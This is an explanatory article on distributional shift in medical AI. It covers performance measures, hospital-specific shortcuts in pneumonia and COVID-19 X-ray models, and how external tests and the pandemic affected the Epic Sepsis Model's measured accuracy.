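# Distributional shift failures of clinical and medical AI systems

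## How data at a new hospital can differ from training data

Distributional shift, which clinical papers often call dataset shift, is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it processes in use. It is a common reason why a medical AI system that does well at one hospital does worse at another, or at the same hospital some years later. Most of these systems are prediction models, which use information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a series of blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop it.

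The problem is about as old as medical computing. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) recounts that in 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and that it failed on data from elsewhere. Later sections cover four well-documented modern cases: pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays, COVID-19 prediction models, the Epic Sepsis Model, and Google's diabetic eye screening in Thailand.

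### Training and testing

Developers start with data from past patients whose outcomes they already know. Each patient supplies a pair made up of the inputs, x (pixels, vital signs, age), and the label, y (whether the patient had the disease). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which developers split these pairs into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. Developers use the validation set to monitor progress during training. At the end, they use the test set to measure performance on patients whose data played no part in the fitting.

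A held-out test set of this kind is good at catching overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that exist in the training set only by chance, because the score drops when those patterns don't recur in the test patients. It doesn't catch reliance on patterns specific to the hospital, which recur in both sets. Suppose a hospital orders a certain blood test only when a doctor is already worried. An order for that test then predicts illness equally well in the training and test sets, because the same doctors placed the orders in both. At a hospital that runs the test on everyone, an order predicts nothing. A bigger test set from the first hospital would not help, since it would only measure performance at that hospital more precisely. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent"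 because both come from one source, even though no patient appears in both.

Internal validation tests a model on new data from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on data from other hospitals, although some statisticians also use the term for a test on later patients at the original hospital. Success at one external hospital does not show that a model will work at others. Lasko and colleagues note that adding a second hospital's data to the training set can restore performance there, but performance at a third hospital can still be close to random.

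### How to measure a loss

Whether a model has got worse depends on the performance measure used. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the main performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) was 49%.

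AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the probabilities would then be too low to justify major surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer.

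In practice staff act on a cut-off. In a hospital warning system this is the alert threshold, the score at or above which the system notifies them. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them with malignant tumours, and left 316 unflagged, 20 of them with malignant tumours. Three measures come out of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
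- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know when an alert arrives than sensitivity or specificity. Those two measure accuracy separately in patients with and without the condition, and nobody yet knows which group the patient belongs to.

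Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates of disease. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. ADNEX was miscalibrated despite its high AUC, as the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

### What can change between hospitals

Write p(x, y) for how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Distributional shift means that p(x, y) in use differs from p(x, y) in training. It helps to break the joint distribution into parts, which works in two ways:

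p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of inputs, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, p(y|x) is the risk of disease for a patient with given inputs, and p(x|y) is the mix of inputs among patients with the disease or among those without it.

**A change in the inputs, p(x).** *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to older ones. If the risk at each age is the same in both groups, a model that learned the correct risk at every age would still predict it correctly. But the model may be wrong at ages where the training data included few patients.

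AUC can fall at a new hospital even when every predicted risk is correct, if the patients there are more alike than those in the training data, because similar patients are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an external validation of 104 cardiovascular models, in which the median AUC dropped from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so roughly a third of the drop came from the patients being more alike.

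New equipment can also change x while the patients stay the same. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set the threshold of a breast-cancer detector on images from one make of scanner, then ran it on images from three others. AUC held up, so the scores still separated the cancers, but the threshold was in the wrong place, which substantially changed the balance of sensitivity and specificity. On one make, in Hungary, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one) was only 0.295. Rescaling the scores to match their original distribution, without using any diagnoses, raised this to 0.651. Strictly, this is more than a change in p(x), because the same pixel values may indicate a different risk on a different machine.

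**A change in prevalence, p(y).** Patients with the disease look as they did before, and so do patients without it, but the proportions differ. In an ovarian cancer study that Van Calster and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. The effect on alerts follows from a formula that Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, set out:

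positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Among 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 of the 200 patients who have the disease and 80 of the 800 who don't, so 180 of its 260 alerts are correct, or about 69%. At 1% prevalence, the same model flags 9 of the 10 patients who have the disease and 99 of the 990 who don't, so only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, or about 8%.

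A change in disease prevalence doesn't alter a model's AUC if scores within the diseased and healthy groups are distributed as before. AUC measures how often a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one, which doesn't depend on the relative size of the groups. This makes it a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward will get. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the example of warning scores for deterioration in hospital patients, which occurs on roughly 2% of patient-days. At that prevalence and 99% sensitivity, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% halves the positive predictive value, from about two thirds to one third.

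Holding sensitivity and specificity at 90% is a simplification. Both depend on case mix, the make-up of a hospital's patients by illness, severity and age, because borderline cases are the easiest to get wrong. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing clear hospital cases with unrelated controls, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. At 10% prevalence, 78% of positive results would be correct using the first pair of figures, but only 50% using the second. Changing the prevalence in the formula therefore corrects for only part of the difference between two hospitals.

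**The relation p(y|x) can change**, so that patients with the same recorded characteristics face a different risk. This happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% (Van Calster et al., 2023). Surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved, so patients with a given set of risk factors were less likely to die. AUC showed no systematic decline, staying between 0.79 and 0.85, because the model still ranked riskier patients above safer ones. Monitoring AUC alone would therefore not have revealed that the model was overestimating mortality almost threefold by the end of the period.

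EuroSCORE's patients had also become older on average, and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so p(x) had changed along with p(y|x). Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare. The distinction still matters because reweighting the training data to resemble the new patients can help when only the inputs have changed, but it cannot correct for a change in how risk depends on those inputs.

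### When the label changes

Sometimes the patients and their care stay the same but the definition of the outcome, y, changes. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection. The Sepsis-3 definition replaced the signs of inflammation used in Sepsis-2 with signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient with the same fever and blood results could have sepsis under one definition but not the other. The way hospitals record a diagnosis can also change. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals filed earlier cases under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

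In the notation above, this is also a change in p(y|x). Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift and see no clear remedy other than recalibrating or partly redoing the labels. If an external validation defines the disease differently from the training data, some of the measured loss in performance comes from that difference in definition. Lasko and colleagues therefore group mismatched definitions with overfitting, as faults that researchers can control, and separate them from real differences in disease and practice.

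### Where the changes come from

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts the causes by what changes in the hospital: technology, population and setting, or behaviour. It uses "dataset shift" a little more narrowly than the definition above, for mismatches that make a system underperform. The letter provides a checklist for clinicians and the committees that oversee AI, and one event on it can change several parts of p(x, y) at once.

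Data can shift when a hospital gets new scanners, introduces new laboratory tests, or updates its patient record software. For example, a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out test set (Van Calster et al., 2023). When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The model had relied heavily on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Replacing a hospital's scanners would have removed much of the information the model used, and the ordinary test set did not reveal this weakness.

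Changes to imaging equipment are routine. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 breast X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. They also cite a study in which an upgrade sharpened images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet led an AI system to recall about four times as many women.

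Finlayson and colleagues describe an urban hospital whose patient population changes when it acquires primary care practices in a rural area. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* reports that a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where it was developed and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data and that only a third of the studies had tested their models on such data.

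Data can shift when doctors, patients or administrators change their behaviour. New billing incentives are the clearest example. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among these patients fell. Hospitals giving the diagnosis to milder cases would explain this better than an epidemic would. For a model that takes its labels from billing codes, the label y changed without a matching change in the patients.

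A model can also cause its own shift. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) point out that if staff respond to a high predicted risk with effective treatment, some of the predicted events never happen. These prevented events look the same as false alarms in the hospital's records.

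## Pneumonia and COVID-19 models trained on data pooled from different sources

When a model does badly at a second hospital, an obvious remedy is to add X-rays from that hospital to the training set. This gives the model more varied images to learn from, but it may also introduce a new shortcut. If the disease is much more common at one hospital than at the other, the model can score well just by recognising which hospital an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Two years later, many COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the same fault.

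### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

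The model was a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition system, which takes in the pixels of an X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. The team trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back 20% of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only for testing. The AUCs were:

| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets combined | Indiana |
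|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was statistically significantly worse on external data than on internal data in three of the five comparisons. The NIH model did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model did worse at NIH, and the pooled model's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The drops at Indiana for the two single-hospital models were not significant.

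The 0.931 is odd because the pooled model scored only 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, about the same as the models trained on data from each hospital alone. Pooling had not made the network any better at telling which patients within a hospital had pneumonia.

### How the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86

A model could score X-rays by source alone, giving every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. Many pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, would then have tied scores, and AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking.

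Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia at the two hospitals, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, or 91.5%. Of the 138,648 without pneumonia, 110,767 came from NIH, or 79.9%. A random pair therefore falls out as follows:

- In 73.1% of pairs (0.915 × 0.799), the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the ranking is correct.
- In 25.2%, both are from the same hospital and tie.
- In 1.7%, the pneumonia X-ray is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai, so the ranking is wrong.

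The AUC is 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857, which is also the average of the two shares, 91.5% and 79.9%. When Zech and colleagues ranked the actual test patients this way, they got an AUC of 0.861.

By the same arithmetic, modest skill within each hospital plus recognition of the hospital is enough to produce the AUC of 0.931. Pairs within Mount Sinai make up 18.4% of the total and pairs within NIH 6.8%. A model that ranked these pairs as well as the pooled model did, and otherwise always ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH images, would have an AUC of 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.731, or about 0.93.

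### Whether networks can recognise the hospital, and whether they use it

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

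Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the network may have used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Training on data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The team learned only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were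 stored with black and white inverted.

These results show that the images contain the information, but not that a pneumonia model relies on it. To test for reliance, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
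|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well at Indiana as it did internally. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal AUC rose, but performance at Indiana did not improve. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because the cohort size and total number of cases stayed fixed. Whether skewed training made performance at Indiana worse is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals there for the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

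### What the pneumonia study leaves open

The intervals are wide because only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed real drops in the two single-hospital models' performance.

Labelling methods also differed by site. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports was trained on 405 hand-labelled examples, and it counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility. NIH's software applied a stricter rule, and human curators labelled the Indiana reports. Some of the gap in prevalence, and some of the performance loss between NIH and Mount Sinai, may therefore be due to labelling rather than patients or equipment.

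Among the three models trained on the natural data, the pooled one had the highest AUC at Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.756 for Mount Sinai's and 0.725 for NIH's, though the intervals again overlapped. On this evidence, pooling wasn't a mistake. It mainly harmed the performance estimate, since a hospital that bought the pooled model because of its 0.931 AUC would have expected far too much of it.

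In other cases pooling does make the model itself worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public chest X-ray datasets, singly and in pairs, for nine labels. They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each of two hospitals, and recorded the lowest group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

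In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be predicted correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as expected if the model used the hospital as a shortcut. The extra data often made predictions worse for pneumonia but almost always improved them for an enlarged heart, which is easier to predict. Compton and colleagues found that equalising prevalence before training, as in the balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues, often helped but sometimes left the model worse than one trained on a single hospital.

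External validation can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that learned to detect the tube could pass tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

### COVID-19 images from separate datasets

In early 2020, few COVID-19 X-rays were available, so researchers often took their positive cases from one public collection and their controls from another. Both shares in the calculation above are then 100%, and an image's source alone gives a perfect AUC of 1. Joseph Janizek, who studied these models at the University of Washington, called this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the university's Allen School (2021). He noted that techniques for reducing milder confounding don't work when the association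 is perfect.

The review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) describes one group that tested its model on cases from China and controls from the United States and reported a C index (equivalent here to AUC) of 0.996. A network that could only tell Chinese scans from American ones would have done equally well.

The broadest review of COVID-19 imaging models is *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021). It covered papers from January to early October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 remained after initial screening and 62 after a quality check. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical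 use.

The quality check was mostly about documentation. Papers failed if they left out details that another team would need to reproduce the work, such as how the researchers prepared the images or chose the final model. The remaining studies were therefore the better-documented ones, and they still had serious problems. The review's preprint, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), gives a breakdown for the 61 studies it included:

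- Sixteen used a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as controls, commonly without mentioning the patients' ages. With adults as the COVID-19 cases, a model could score well by telling adults from children.
- Forty-seven did only internal validation.
- Forty-five had a high risk of bias in their choice of participants.

The reviewers also describe "Frankenstein datasets", which combine existing collections under a new name. Because the components overlap, researchers can train and test on the same images while believing they have two independent sources. One team reported an external validation on a dataset that contained both of the team's training datasets.

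These faults in study design become a distributional shift problem when the model is used at a hospital where the COVID-19 patients and the controls are all adults imaged on the same scanner. Neither age nor scanner distinguishes the two groups there, so the shortcut fails. Poor documentation, the reason most of the papers were excluded, is a separate problem and gives little evidence of how a model would perform elsewhere.

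Roberts and colleagues judged models by reading the papers that described them. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Janizek and Su-In Lee built models like the published ones and tested them. They trained hundreds of versions to account for randomness in training, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The Allen School article reports that performance stayed high on held-out images from the original sources, but accuracy fell by half on images from other sources.

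Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a model's output, highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm in addition to or instead of the lungs. The team then trained models on a dataset from a single region, expecting this to be safer, but saw a similar drop on outside data. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent because hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. The study therefore provides evidence about what the models learned but does not document harm to patients.

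Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022.

### Models that predicted the course of COVID-19

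Most COVID-19 prediction models did not use images. The final update of the review by Wynants and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) covers 731 models or validations of models from the first year of the pandemic. It appraises only the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or become seriously ill, because by then tests were widely available and diagnostic models were less needed. The reviewers rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk.

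The most common reason was too little data, which affected 67% of the 606 models. Half of the models came from datasets of about 414 patients or fewer, and the median number of patients with the outcome of interest was 74. Evaluation was inappropriate or incomplete for 56% of the models, often without a proper check of calibration, and missing data were handled badly for 48%. For a quarter of the models, the statistical analysis was the only part of the study not rated low risk, so a better analysis of the same data could have fixed the problem.

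A high risk of bias is a judgement about how researchers carried out a study, not a measure of how the model performs in use. It means the reported accuracy is probably too high. The 90% is therefore not a failure rate, and little of it concerns distributional shift. For example, a model that overfits 74 events will also perform worse than reported on new patients at its own hospital.

The reviewers identified eight models with adequate performance in studies at low risk of bias. Four are versions of QCovid, which estimates the risk of hospital admission and death in the UK population. The others are the PRIEST score for emergency departments and three models for patients already in hospital: ISARIC4C Deterioration, Carr's and Xie's. Even for these eight, Wynants and colleagues recommended further validation rather than immediate use. Later tests had shown that vaccination, new variants and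 changes in treatment could worsen the models' calibration.

### Newer chest X-ray models

Chest X-ray models still pick up the source of an image in recent tests, but findings differ on how much this harms diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used a classifier that told four public datasets apart almost perfectly, even though they had kept only one X-ray view to make the images more alike. They also trained seven network designs on each dataset and tested them on the other three. One typical network, trained on NIH images, had an average AUC of 0.921 on images from NIH and 0.516, close to guessing, on images from Stanford Hospital.

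In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found a much smaller drop between the same two hospitals. They used the NIH images to train the type of network Zech and colleagues had used. On the eight findings labeled in both datasets, its average AUC was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. On a different group of findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi.

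The move from NIH to Stanford data cannot by itself explain why performance fell to near chance in one study and by 0.03 in the other. The labels are one likely reason. Chapagai and colleagues tested against the consensus of several radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of the Stanford and Boston labels for Rafferty and Rajan and often disagreed with the software's labels. The studies also differed in which images and findings they used.

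Chapagai and colleagues tested the model at Stanford with the alert thresholds they had set on NIH data. Sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, or about one of the 121 X-rays that showed it. The AUC for this finding was still above 0.82, so the model generally ranked X-rays with fluid above those without it. A hospital that installed the model unchanged would have missed nearly all cases of fluid in the lungs, though thresholds set on local data might have recovered many of them.

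Foundation models, which developers train once on large image collections and then adapt to many tasks, also respond to the source of an image. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared which X-rays 18 public models treated as most alike. Agreement between models depended more on the source dataset and the X-ray view than on the medical findings. Like the 2018 network that identified the hospital an X-ray came from, this result shows that models pick up information about the source, but not that their diagnoses rely on it. An experiment that deliberately varied disease prevalence between sources would test that more directly.

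There is more direct evidence that foundation models use other shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that adds a single disease to a normal X-ray so that researchers can see how a diagnostic model's other predictions change. In every model tested, including two foundation models, adding one disease changed the predicted probabilities of unrelated diseases.

Roberts and colleagues and DeGrave's team both recommended using saliency maps or similar tools to check what a model has learned. DeGrave's team found shortcuts by using them across many images, but they seem much less useful for catching individual mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues tried to detect wrong predictions by combining the model's confidence with a measure of how closely its saliency map focused on the chest. Adding this measure barely improved detection at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for one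 of their two networks.

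## The Epic Sepsis Model across hospitals, definitions and the pandemic

Unlike the chest X-ray models in the previous section, which were mostly research projects, the Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. Its measured accuracy has varied widely, and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* uses the model as its opening example of dataset shift. Much of the variation, though, comes from how researchers defined sepsis and which of the model's scores they counted.

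About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

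### How version 1 works

Epic Systems sells patient record software to more than half of US hospitals and released the sepsis model in 2018. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs come from the patient's record and include age, laboratory results and medications such as antibiotics. Epic developed and checked the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations.

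The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, who describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, chose 6.

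### The 2021 test at Michigan

Singh and his colleagues published the best-known test of version 1 of the model in 2021. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At a threshold of 6, the model gave alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The positive predictive value was 12%, while 7% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the probability that a patient had sepsis or would develop it.

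Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whom the model might have helped them treat sooner.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

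The threshold argument is only a partial answer. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model missed two thirds of the cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. TechTarget describes a study at five other hospitals in which thresholds of 8 to 10 made the model more specific than simple clinical scores, but it also missed a larger share of true cases. The choice of threshold doesn't affect AUC, so it can't explain the drop to 0.63.

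### Why Epic and Michigan got different results

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. The first is that Epic took its sepsis labels from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. The Michigan team instead used either public health surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes backed by recorded signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

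The second reason is timing, because Epic dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and it can't learn from cases they overlooked. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said. He said Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

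Using antibiotics as an input can also make the model appear to predict sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score rises at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:55. A test that counts every score before 10:55 would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the score rose.

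Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. In 85% of those with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

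| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis were the same in all three rows. The choice of scores alone moved the AUC from better than Epic's own figures to no better than chance. A gap as large as the one between Epic's and Michigan's AUCs could therefore arise without any difference in patients.

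Less information about a patient is available early in a stay, so the model's reliance on doctors' decisions does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 reflects how much harder early prediction is, reliance on clinicians' actions may account for the other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop.

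### Differences between hospitals

Distributional shift is still possible, since Michigan was not one of the organisations that supplied Epic's development data and its patients may well have been different. Comparisons across several hospitals provide better evidence. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study by Patrick Lyons, Singh and colleagues of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

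This is an effect of case mix. A fast heart rate and abnormal blood results stand out in someone who came in for a routine operation, but many cancer patients have them without sepsis. However, it is hard to say which of these characteristics matters most, because there are only nine hospitals and sicker patients often have several of the characteristics at once.

A test in Houston shows how hard it is to find the cause when several things change together. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

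Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences from Epic's development data probably explain much of the poor result, since most of their patients were Hispanic or Black. But they also used a different definition of sepsis and studied patients who had only just arrived at the hospital, and they did not test the effect of race separately. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, instead of only within the six-hour window, sensitivity rose to about 42% and positive predictive value to 31%.

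### The surge in alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) used data from Michigan and three other health systems to check whether alerts had increased. They applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

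From three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the 24 hospitals' daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

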